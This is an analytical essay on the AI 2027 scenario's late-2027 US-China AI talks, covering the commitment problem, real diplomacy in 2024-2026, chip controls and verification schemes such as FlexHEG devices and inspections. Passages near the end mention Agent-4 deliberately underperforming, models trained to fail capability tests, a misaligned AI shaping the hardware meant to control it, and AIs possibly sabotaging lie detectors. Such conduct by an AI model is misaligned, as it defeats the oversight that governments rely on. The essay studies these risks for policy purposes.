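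In December 2027 neither country can do much to the other by hacking, because both have adopted extreme security measures and DeepCent works entirely inside the Centralized Development Zone. American cyberattacks, and China's precautions against them, still slow DeepCent by about 25%, while OpenBrain loses less. The difference in chips therefore matters more than it did. A Chinese company with fewer chips could once make up for them with better ideas, and the AI Futures Project gives the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 as an example. Now AI systems do all of the AI research in both countries, and the side with more chips can run more of them and more of their experiments.

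China has therefore caught up just as it expects to start falling behind. Its fear is justified in the story, though the American lead grows slowly. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, and American sabotage is slowing China's progress by 40%.

Beijing wants both countries to slow down, and it considers going to war if it can't get that. It was already preparing to invade Taiwan, where TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, produces more than 80% of America's AI chips. An invasion would probably cut off most of the new American supply, which could keep America's lead from growing. But it would do little to shrink that lead, because OpenBrain's advantage is in the chips already in American data centres, and China would lose the Taiwanese chips it smuggles in.

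War would also be very dangerous for both sides. In August the White House asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres as a last resort. Kokotajlo and Lifland refer readers to a report arguing that nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other could destroy it, partly applies to advanced AI.

### Five options and no agreement

China first approached American diplomats in August, when its AI was two months behind America's. The Americans had been considering what an AI arms control treaty might look like, including whether the two countries could avoid nuclear war if AI threatened to undo nuclear deterrence, and whether both could halt research if somebody found evidence of an AI going rogue. Large data centres are hard to hide, and nuclear treaties offered a starting point. But the administration preferred to extend America's lead on its own, so China's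 overtures produced no deal.

By December the capability gap has gone and the two sides debate actual proposals. The AI Futures Project lists five:

- **Do nothing.** Both projects continue as they are.
- **Go to war.**
- **Pause.** Both countries stop developing AI altogether, or go "cold turkey".
- **Merge the research into one international project.** The models are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964.
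- **Create an international regulator.** It would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and would monitor whether AI systems are aligned and whether they have dangerous military uses.

The pause is the simplest of the three cooperative options but the worst for OpenBrain, which has just acquired 30% of the world's compute and wants to use it. A joint project would require each side to show the other its algorithms and model weights. Both sides have spent a year guarding these secrets, and China has also been stealing them. A regulator would require less disclosure, but its inspectors would have to enter sites that both countries have closed to outsiders.

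None of the five is simply a slower pace, although China wants a mutual slowdown. A regulator could enforce one by limiting how fast each side may go. The AI Futures Project recommended a deal of this kind in 2026. Larsen told Axios that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", with companies in several countries moving forward slowly. The diplomats in the scenario, by contrast, have only weeks to choose between stopping completely, building together and accepting inspectors.

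The talks fail for political reasons, according to the AI Futures Project. Engineers in both countries think they could check whether the other side was complying, and both governments have already been working on the methods. But neither government wants to look as if it gave in, and neither believes the technology can guarantee the other's honesty, so the talks end without an agreement.

That explanation is a little too simple. A leader who doubts that a device can catch cheating is making a technical judgement, which may be wrong, and a good demonstration might change his mind. The fear of looking weak is political, but it explains only part of the failure. The American public has turned against AI, and many voters would welcome a pause, which a president could present as a response to the Agent-4 scandal. Another obstacle would remain even if the inspections worked perfectly and nobody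 cared about looking weak.

### Promises that a stronger country would not keep

The political scientist James Fearon described this obstacle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should always be some peaceful division that both prefer. One of Fearon's explanations for why states sometimes fight anyway is the commitment problem. A deal may suit both sides today, but one side expects to be stronger later, and nothing will then stop it from breaking its promise.

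Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States and China are dividing a prize worth 1, and that each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. If China would win a war with probability p, it can expect p − 0.1 from fighting, and the United States can expect 1 − p − 0.1. Both therefore prefer peace if China's share of the prize is between p − 0.1 and p + 0.1. Now suppose that China's chance of winning is 0.4 today and will fall to 0.2 as the United States gets stronger.

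| | Today | Later |
|---|---|---|
| China's chance of winning | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| What China can expect from war | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| What the United States can expect from war | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Chinese shares that both sides prefer to war | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

Today, a deal that gives China a share of 0.4 and the United States 0.6 is comfortably better than war for both countries. Later, however, the United States could expect 0.7 from war, so it would demand new terms that left China with at most 0.3, and China would accept as little as 0.1 to avoid fighting. China can foresee this. If it fights today, it can expect 0.3, which is as much as it could hope to have later under any promise the United States would keep. The promise of 0.4 is therefore worth 0.4 to China only if something binds the United States to it.

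The danger depends on how large the shift in power is compared with the cost of war. Without a binding promise, the most China can keep later is its later chance of winning (0.2) plus America's cost of war (0.1), or 0.3. The least it will accept now is its present chance (0.4) minus its own cost (0.1), which is also 0.3. The two amounts are equal because the shift of 0.2 equals the two sides' costs combined. If China's chance were going to fall to 0.1, the United States would later concede no more than 0.2, and China would do better to fight at once. If war cost each side 0.3 instead of 0.1, the United States could expect only 0.5 from a later war. It would keep 0.6 by honoring a promise to give China 0.4, so it would have no reason to break that promise.

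### Does December 2027 fit?

Fearon's argument fits well in some ways. China expects its position to get worse because OpenBrain has five times its compute, and no court or world government can make Washington keep its word. China is considering war so that it can act before its chances fall, as Fearon's argument would predict. The American consolidation in November makes the problem worse. If OpenBrain had kept its old 20% of the world's compute, a China that had just drawn level with it would have had less reason to fear the future.

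The commitment problem also differs from the doubt that the AI Futures Project describes, which is each government's worry that the other will cheat in secret. Better inspections could deal with secret cheating, but they couldn't stop the United States from openly leaving the treaty in 2029, once it was strong enough not to need one. So the later deal relies on more than inspections. The two AI systems agree to design chips and an AI that will enforce the deal regardless of what either government wants by then.

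But China doesn't go to war in December, and the example helps to explain this only if the cost of war is much higher than 0.1, as it surely is between two nuclear powers. In the model, a higher cost makes an American promise more believable, which should make a deal easier to reach, so there must be another reason the talks fail. The most likely is that the United States gains by waiting. If Washington thinks China won't fight, it can expect better terms every month. The President makes this bet in February 2028, when he rejects a compromise and chooses to race, hoping that China won't go to war.

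China is asking for a mutual slowdown rather than a share of a prize. A slowdown would hold the balance of power roughly where it is, keeping China's chance near 0.4. If both sides could enforce it, it would remove the cause of the commitment problem, but the United States would have to give up the growing strength it has just gained from the November sale. Fearon discusses this kind of difficulty with strategic territory, where a state that hands over land also hands over the means to demand more. Compute is similar because any chips that either side gives up or switches off will weaken it in the next negotiation.

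His other main explanation for war may be just as relevant. States know their own strength better than their rivals do, and they have reasons to bluff about it. In August American counter-intelligence caught the last Chinese spy inside OpenBrain, and both companies have since sealed themselves off. Beijing can count American chips but can't easily tell how good Safer-1 is, and Washington has just lost a two-month lead. Each side could believe it was about to fall behind. In that case each would want a deal that binds the other, and neither would trust what the other's diplomats said about the balance of power.

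The side that is getting stronger can get round a commitment problem by making a concession in advance that it can't take back. The obvious concession here is chips for China, because they would also slow the shift in power. In the scenario, Washington does the opposite and tightens its export controls as soon as the talks end. In real life, chips have been central to the dispute between the two governments since their first meeting about AI.

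### Geneva and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Biden. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, says the meeting produced no meaningful progress.

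The real talks in Geneva in 2024 broke down much earlier in the process than the fictional ones. The delegations had no common agenda, so the question of whether to trust a promise never came up. In the scenario, both governments have a list of options in December 2027, and engineers who think they can check compliance.

That November the two presidents agreed at a summit in Lima that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The second round of AI talks never took place. The dialogue stopped after Donald Trump returned to office in early 2025, according to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese academic account from Fudan University.

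Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi Jinping agreed to restart talks on AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who has led on the subject for the American side, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Neither government would have to limit its own AI under such a protocol, and neither would give the other an advantage by agreeing to it.

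Bessent also said that the United States could hold these talks because "we are in the lead". In the scenario, the American lead instead makes Washington uninterested in China's overtures in August 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argued similarly to Bessent in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, saying that Trump's confidence in the American position gave him more room to approve discussions. Chan added that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

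Bessent's experience doesn't contradict the scenario, because a leading country may be happy to discuss dangers from third parties and still refuse to discuss its lead. Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead, and thought China wanted to discuss guardrails only because of the American lead. Fudan University's account disputes the size of that lead. It cites a Stanford report in which the best American model beat the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on the Arena benchmark in March 2026, although American private investment in AI was about 23 times as large.

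### Chips as a bargaining counter

In the scenario, Washington tightens its chip controls in August and again in December 2027. Actual US policy in 2026 was less consistent. In January the Commerce Department issued rules for reviewing exports of some advanced chips to China case by case. The seller would pay the US government part of the revenue, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing. During the May summit, Reuters reported that the department had approved about ten Chinese companies to each buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are less advanced than its best.

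If all ten had bought their full quota, China would have received about 750,000 chips, or roughly 750,000 H100-equivalents, since the H200 has the same raw speed as the H100 and more memory. Kokotajlo and Lifland put China's total for mid-2026 at 3 million H100-equivalents and counted only about 250,000 of them as legal imports. The approvals were large enough to matter for the compute gap that the scenario's December events depend on.

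By 25 May, however, Nvidia had delivered none of the H200s. Trump said that China had decided against buying them because it wanted to develop its own. According to Fudan University's account, the reason was the American conditions. Somebody could tamper with the chips or install a backdoor while they were in American hands for testing, and Washington would get a share of the revenue each time China built a data centre. Chinese chips made up more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments within China in 2025, so Beijing had an alternative, though a weaker one.

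A payment in chips would solve the commitment problem only if China believed that the United States couldn't take it back, and China doesn't believe this. If the chips had a hidden switch, the United States could still change its mind. In the scenario, Washington orders tracking devices in December 2027, which would give China the same worry about any American chip it received.

Many Americans don't want to sell advanced technology to China at all. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the summit that it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to a country that could copy it and overtake the United States. A House committee advanced a bill to further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and the White House accused groups based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

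Singer, who supports the talks, rejects any exchange of "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax its controls in return for Chinese promises to make AI safer. He thinks a grand bargain to end the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. American caution is reasonable here because China would keep any chips it received but could drop its safety promises the following year. China has the same problem with an American promise in the example.

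Singer proposes that the two sides compare how they test models for extreme risks, without revealing methods for getting dangerous information out of a model or the specialist biological data that some models contain. He sees more common ground than in 2024, because Chinese researchers now do similar work. Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for these risks, and one of Anthropic's founders said the results resembled his company's.

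### The agreement of September 2026

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump to secure a strong international agreement to end the race. The two countries' negotiators discussed AI during their trade consultations, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report in China Daily from the state news agency Xinhua. At the summit the presidents agreed to much less than the Examiner piece had urged. They would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue, with its next session in November.

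The two governments described the agreement slightly differently. The Chinese foreign ministry called the talks the China–US AI Dialogue and said they would cover both risks and benefits. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said the leaders had agreed to adopt the term. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

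Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November, a week before the next meeting, which was due to take place in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit of 18–19 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

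An incident channel addresses a danger the scenario largely ignores. OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems in July. If something similar happened to important Chinese systems, Beijing would need a way to find out whether it was a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and called a hotline a possible step in the right direction. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told AFP that the hotline's usefulness would depend on whether the agreement defined an "incident" and on who would answer at each end.

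In the scenario's December, though, the two governments understand each other fairly well. China fears a permanent American lead, and the United States intends to have one. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a war, but it wouldn't give either country a reason to slow down. The real agenda covers only a small part of the last of the five options of December 2027, an exchange of testing methods with no regulator to inspect anything. It includes no pause or joint research.

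China also wants things outside this agenda, mostly on trade. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), published by Global Times, another state outlet, quotes Chen Jing of a Beijing research institute warning that American chip controls and investment checks could raise costs and break up supply chains. On 27 October the US government announced that civilian agencies must remove products made by DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, from their computer systems. According to Fudan University's account, China is willing to discuss AI safety and stable supplies but is unlikely to accept conditional chip sales in place of fair market access. According to the same account, chips are the most easily verified test of whether either side is sincere.

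In November a scandal at Nvidia drew attention to the alleged smuggling of its best chips into China and ended with its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigning. Analysts who spoke to The Straits Times expected the talks to go ahead anyway. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced a discussion for 23 November on how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the incident channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

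IFP wants Washington to use the dialogue to address issues closer to those left unresolved in the scenario. It recommends that the two countries write joint guidelines for managing very rapid AI progress and start preparing ways to verify an agreement, in case they ever need one. It also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to give the United States more time and leverage.

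These two recommendations are in tension. A larger American lead may make China more eager to reach a deal, as it does in the scenario, but it also gives China more reason to doubt that the United States would honour one. Work on verification can begin before anyone settles that question, and would be much harder to start in the few weeks that the fictional diplomats have.

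## The ways of checking compliance listed in December 2027

AI 2027's account of the December talks includes a box on verification, the methods each country could use to confirm that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. Neither government trusts the other, so the methods have to work even if one side tries to cheat. The AI Futures Project lists four: spying, switching off the chips under inspection, attaching devices that report what the chips are doing, and using AI to detect lies. The talks fail even though engineers on both sides think a good scheme is possible.

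### Spying

Each country could use spies, hackers and satellites to look for large training runs in the other. This can start at once and needs nobody's permission. The AI Futures Project calls it the most vulnerable of the four methods, because a country could train an AI at a secret site with very tight security.

In the scenario, spying is also at its weakest when the diplomats need it, because both AI projects have largely shut out spies and hackers. Electricity use is harder to hide than software. The AI Futures Project puts the power draw of the Chinese zone's 5 million H100-equivalents at 4 gigawatts, or 0.8 kilowatts each. A secret site with 5% of China's compute, about 420,000 H100-equivalents, would need about a third of a gigawatt, the output of a modest power station.

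Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect intelligence agencies to search satellite images for unexplained new buildings, watch factories that could become data centres, and notice when AI researchers change their behaviour. Agencies have done similar work on nuclear weapons, helping international inspectors identify undeclared sites.

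Once a data centre has been found, it may still be unclear whether it is answering customers' questions or training a more capable AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification study mentions power draw and network bandwidth as clues that outsiders could use to tell different kinds of work apart. Inspectors need to go inside the data centre to get stronger evidence.

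### Switching the chips off

The easiest promise to check is that nobody uses the chips. Inspectors visit the data centres and confirm that the GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) are off. They don't need to know what a chip was computing, so neither country reveals its algorithms. The AI Futures Project considers this the most reliable method because it is so simple, but also extremely costly. Much of the remote work that AI has taken over would stop along with the research.

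Inspectors can only visit the sites they know about. The AI Futures Project expects each government to assume that the other has kept a few hidden clusters. It thinks this might be fine in the short run, but that over the years the advantage would pass to the country with better smugglers and spies.

AI 2027's example of a 5% hidden share of compute is quite plausible given the scenario's own numbers. The AI Futures Project expects Chinese smugglers to have brought about 450,000 H100-equivalents into China by mid-2026, roughly 5% of the compute China owns in late 2027. No American seller would have a reliable record of where those chips went.

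### Devices that report on the chips

Hardware-enabled mechanisms would let both countries keep their chips running. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* notes that the basic idea is already in use, since every iPhone contains a subsystem called the Secure Enclave, which uses hardware to protect security. A treaty device would have a harder job because it would have to protect one government's interests inside a machine that belongs to another.

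The AIs in the scenario propose a plan "along the lines of FlexHEGs". FlexHEG stands for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a real proposal that the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) set out several months before AI 2027. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, developed it further for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. If the two countries adopted the plan in the scenario, it would work roughly like this:

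1. Each country registers all of its cutting-edge AI chips with the other.
2. Engineers from both countries design the device together, so that neither has to trust the other's work.
3. Each side supervises as the other installs the devices.
4. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second, smaller chip, the "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which checks whether the work follows the agreed rules.
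5. Inspectors return regularly to look for signs of tampering.

The guarantee processor holds a secret digital key, which it uses to sign statements about what the AI chip has done. Devices can combine their statements into a single claim about thousands of chips, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train. The other country can check the signature without seeing the model, the code or the exact amount of computing. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate system wipes the key, and the device can no longer sign statements. The two countries could also have that system permanently disable the AI chip.

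Petrie and colleagues describe two ways to use such devices. The devices could just report, leaving governments to punish violations, or they could block work that breaks the rules. In the stricter version, the processor needs a software update every few months, perhaps every three, and stops the chip if none arrives. An update is valid only if several governments have signed it, so no country can change the rules alone.

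This partly solves the commitment problem in the December talks, because even a powerful country couldn't easily leave the agreement. But Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a country with its own chip factories could leave gradually by making chips without the devices.

They also estimate that such an agreement would hold if a country that cheats has at most a 75% chance of winning the race before the others react, all sides put the chance of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race at 10% or more, and nobody values winning at more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. By a rough calculation, these limits are close to break-even. If the agreement is worth 1, winning 1.5, and losing or catastrophe nothing, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01. If quick detection cut the cheater's chance of winning to 50%, cheating would be worth only about 0.68. An American president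 who thought he was likely to win, and who didn't much fear a catastrophe, would expect to gain more by cheating than by complying.

### Who designs the device, and who watches the factory?

China would have good reason to fear a hidden weakness in an American-designed device, and Americans would fear the same of a Chinese one. Aarne and Petrie point out that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. They describe three ways to address this. Experts from both countries could examine an existing design in detail. They could instead design a new one together and justify each choice to one another. Or each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different answers.

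The last approach would cost more, perhaps 10% of the AI chip's price, while using one processor might cost 5%. It still needs an enclosure that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting one country's enclosure inside the other's.

Arms control is an encouraging precedent for inspection but a discouraging one for chips. For two decades American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and x-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. But according to the essay *If you can't trust then verify*, the two countries never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, because each feared that the other's spies would secretly add something to it. Each did trust its own chips, which favours the approach in which both countries contribute a processor.

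The factories need watching too. Aarne and Petrie would have cameras and resident inspectors at every stage, send finished processors to randomly chosen test centres, and take about one device in a thousand apart. If a country doctored n devices and inspectors sampled a share p of them, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a thousand, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 doctored devices and a 99% chance with 5,000, but would probably find none in a batch of ten. Sampling is therefore a good defence against secretly training a large model, which would take many doctored chips, but a poor one against misusing or leaking an existing model, for which a few chips might be enough.

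After installation, inspectors would pick chips at random from the register and check that their owners still had them. Aarne and Petrie would also register data centres, chip factories and some of the machines that make chips. They admit that the enclosure could not at first be considered perfectly tamper-proof, so they want inspections.

### What the devices can't see

A device helps only if the two governments can write rules it can apply. The scenario's example is a rule against "pushing the capabilities frontier". A processor can count operations, but it can't easily detect whether an experiment will lead to a better AI. Petrie and colleagues say the devices can separate permitted from forbidden work only where the computation differs. Searching software for weaknesses, for instance, involves the same computation whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

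The device could test each model during training and stop the training if the model becomes too capable. But a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests, and Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. The problem would be worse with an AI like Agent-4, which already performs below its ability on some research when that suits it.

The devices would also cover only the leading edge of AI. Old chips without them would still exist when an agreement started, so Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips and a programme to add devices to some of them. They would probably exempt gaming graphics cards. Petrie and colleagues think some version of their proposal is feasible, but that strong physical security and good checking methods could take several years to develop.

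### Lie detection

With AI lie detection, each country would ask relevant members of the other's government whether they were breaking the treaty. The AI Futures Project accepts that today's lie detectors work badly and that earlier ones were "complete security theater", but thinks advanced AI might solve the problem. It expects politicians to resist because they wouldn't want a tool that made lying harder in general.

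If an otherwise good lie detector wrongly flagged 5% of honest people, a test of 100 honest officials would flag about five of them, and the chance that it flagged none would be under 1%. Neither side could therefore treat one failed test as proof of cheating. A government could also hide a secret project from the officials who were going to be tested, so that they could deny it without lying.

Both governments would also need to trust the AI that built the detector. The AI Futures Project says in a note on the events of July 2028 that China wouldn't trust an American detector and that Chinese AIs might have sabotaged a Chinese one. The same objection applies in December 2027. In October, OpenBrain has some success with a lie detector trained on Agent-4's lies, but the company has that AI's past statements on file, so this is weak evidence that a detector would work on a foreign minister.

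### Could a small hidden data centre keep up?

AI 2027 says that either a moratorium or a device scheme could work despite some cheating. It says a hidden cluster with 5% of the earlier compute could do research only about 5% as fast, and that secret data centres couldn't compete with the big monitored ones, even if the monitored ones started with safer and less capable AI.

This follows if research speed is proportional to compute. But a team that loses most of its chips will drop its least useful experiments first, so its speed may fall by less than its compute does. One simple alternative is that speed follows the square root of compute, which gives a project with 5% of the compute about 22% of the speed. The difference is large:

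| Share of compute hidden | Speed if proportional | Time to make a year's progress | Speed if it follows the square root | Time to make a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100 years | 10% | 10 years |
| 5% | 5% | 20 years | 22% | 4.5 years |
| 10% | 10% | 10 years | 32% | 3.2 years |

The years in this table are years of research at the full speed of the time, and by December 2027 Safer-1 multiplies the pace of algorithmic research by 20. If speed were proportional to compute, a hidden project with AI of that quality and 5% of the compute would still match ordinary human research at full scale (20 × 0.05 = 1). Under the square-root rule, it would go 4.5 times as fast. Under a moratorium, secret AI research would therefore run at roughly its pace before automation, or faster.

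The device scheme would be harder to make work if the cheater ran a better AI than the honest side. For example, the monitored data centres might have 95% of the compute and use Safer-1, while the cheater has 5% and uses an AI like Agent-4, whose multiplier is 70.

| | Share of compute | Speed if proportional | Speed if it follows the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored data centres, multiplier of 20 | 95% | 19x | 19.5x |
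| Hidden data centre, multiplier of 70 | 5% | 3.5x | 15.7x |

Under the first assumption, the AI Futures Project is right by a wide margin. Under the second, the hidden project is almost as fast as everyone else combined. If speed grew slightly more slowly than the square root of compute, the hidden project would be faster.

### What is known about compute and research speed

The AI Futures Project assumes that the compute available for experiments is the main limit on research once AIs do the work. In its scenario, OpenBrain uses only 6% of its compute in March 2027 to run 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human thinking speed. A hidden project could therefore run a large staff of AIs, but experiments would still take a lot of compute, so the AIs would spend much of their time waiting for results.

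AI 2027 gives no measurement to support the 5% figure, and the AI Futures Project calls its multipliers "highly uncertain estimates". Its later numbers don't fit a proportional rule very well either. In February 2028 OpenBrain has about five times China's compute, but its multiplier is 200 against DeepCent's 150. If the 150 doesn't already include the 40% that American sabotage takes off China's progress, DeepCent's effective multiplier is 90, and OpenBrain is about 2.2 times as fast, which is close to the square root of five. The match is suggestive at best, because the two companies have different models and each multiplier compares a company with its own human staff.

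Evidence from 2026 is indirect. IFP reported that AI was doing more and more research work at the leading companies, but that independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in AI progress as of August. Something other than labour, most obviously compute, may be holding research back. But automation was still partial, and Anthropic's own tests suggested that its latest models were above the old trend.

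IFP also described an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on an open problem in AI safety for similar amounts of time. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. If better researchers can achieve that much more in the same time, a small project with excellent AIs may depend less on compute than the AI Futures Project assumes. The evidence for this is limited, however, because the experiment covered only one safety problem.

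Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result. The AI Futures Project estimates that training Agent-4 took roughly 4 × 10²⁸ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. At the chip speed and efficiency it assumes, 420,000 hidden H100-equivalents would need about seven and a half years to repeat that training. If, for illustration, better algorithms cut the requirement to a third every year, a cheater who waited two years before starting would need about ten months.

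Aarne and Petrie answer that better algorithms help large projects too, so whoever has the most compute should stay ahead and can use the lead to build defences. This works if the large projects are free to use the new algorithms, but under a treaty that holds them back, only the cheater would take full advantage of them. The treaty would also have to control research into algorithms, which needs far fewer chips and is harder to detect.

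### How ready the methods were in 2025 and 2026

Researchers wrote a great deal about how to check compliance in these two years. The United Nations scientific brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) described compute as one of the most promising places to check what AI developers do, because advanced AI requires it. The Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) covered a much wider range of methods, from human inspectors and controls on staff to cryptography and AI-enabled devices.

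Work on building the equipment was at an earlier stage. Chipmakers already sell "confidential computing", which encrypts data while a chip processes it and lets the chip prove some facts about its own set-up. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues wrote that the version for AI chips couldn't yet cover jobs that ran on many chips at once, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Existing open-source security chips could be a starting point for the guarantee processor. Early enclosures might have to rely on locks, seals, sensors and cameras.

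Much remained to be done in August 2026, when IFP recommended that a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lead a consortium with industry to build prototypes. IFP also proposed hardware test sites, prize competitions, research programmes at two federal agencies, and the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. A treaty like the one in the scenario would need every major data centre in the US and China to meet that standard.

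US policy on chip location changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export rules that would have imposed extensive security measures on some foreign data centres. Petrie and colleagues hoped these rules would create a market for better devices, but the Trump administration withdrew them that May. Also in May, senators introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. In December 2025 Trump approved licences for certain advanced chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) defended that decision on the ground that AI progress had reached a plateau. Models released in the following months undermined that premise.

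In July 2025, before any tracking law existed, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In the scenario, Washington's December 2027 order would put American tracking devices into chips without involving Chinese engineers in the design, whereas FlexHEG depends on their involvement.

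Some people think the search for a perfect device is a distraction. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes letting human auditors inspect whole laboratories, which needs no special chips. It is responding to sceptics who argue that countries would refuse any inspection that might leak trade secrets, and that methods which protect secrets aren't ready. Such audits could start sooner, but in the scenario they would mean letting foreign auditors into OpenBrain and DeepCent.

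### A draft agreement that relies on inspectors

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025 by four MIRI researchers, describes in detail what an agreement could look like using technology that mostly exists. The United States and China would jointly lead and govern a coalition that would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could continue safely, which might take decades.

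The draft sets limits by the total computing that goes into training a model:

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Agent-4 in the scenario takes about 10,000 times as much. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes an AI dangerous, and because better algorithms will make models trained within any fixed limit more capable over time.

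To apply the limits, governments would first have to find the chips, using sellers' records, mandatory reports, power consumption, whistleblowers and spies. The coalition would then ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the AI Futures Project's figures for chip speed, a cluster of that size would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while the hidden data centre with 5% of China's compute would take less than two hours. The draft therefore wouldn't work with the kind of cheating that AI 2027 treats as harmless for a while.

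Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips from the start, and on-chip devices would come later to allow more uses with fewer visits. *Article VII*, part of a related draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, describes methods inspectors might combine without relying on hardware that a state can't tamper with: cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, operators' own declarations, and repeat runs of the declared work to check that the results match.

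The draft also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Governments would check compliance through interviews and whistleblower protections, drawing on their experience with nuclear and chemical weapons research. Most AI research happens on computers and needs no rare materials, so it would be harder to police than work on plutonium. But without these restrictions, a cap on training would become less effective as algorithms improved.

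Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and that it would risk leaking sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They believe it would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but say the political will doesn't exist.

This design would probably come too late for December 2027 in the scenario. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI before it can automate AI research, but by then OpenBrain's and DeepCent's models already do all of that research. The draft blocks new training but lets people go on using existing models. Running 200,000 copies of a model that can do research is itself a research programme, so the monitors would have to find out what the copies were working on.

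### The AIs' assurances

Governments in the scenario could set up part of the December scheme with existing methods. They know how to keep registers, seal equipment, install cameras, sample products from a factory and confirm that a machine is off. They lack an enclosure that has held up against a determined state and a reliable way for a processor to detect forbidden research. For these, AI 2027 relies on its AIs, which have a plan that seems "likely to be tamper-resistant" and are confident that a fairly strict scheme would work.

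The AIs giving this advice aren't neutral. OpenBrain's best model in December is Safer-1, which is misaligned, and DeepCent suspects the same of its own model. An AI that wants to escape human control has a stake in the design of a device that will control its chips. OpenBrain can read Safer-1's reasoning, so it would probably notice a plot. DeepCent has no comparable check on its model, so Beijing would have to rely on Chinese engineers or American openness.

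As a partial safeguard, Petrie and colleagues suggest using AIs to develop the checking methods and devoting at least as much compute to other AIs that look for flaws. Engineers would also take sample devices apart and compare them with the published design. These checks would help against a sloppy or dishonest designer, but less so if the attackers also had AI far better than any human engineer, as both countries soon do in the scenario. No test in the 2020s could show that an enclosure would survive an attack using such AI.

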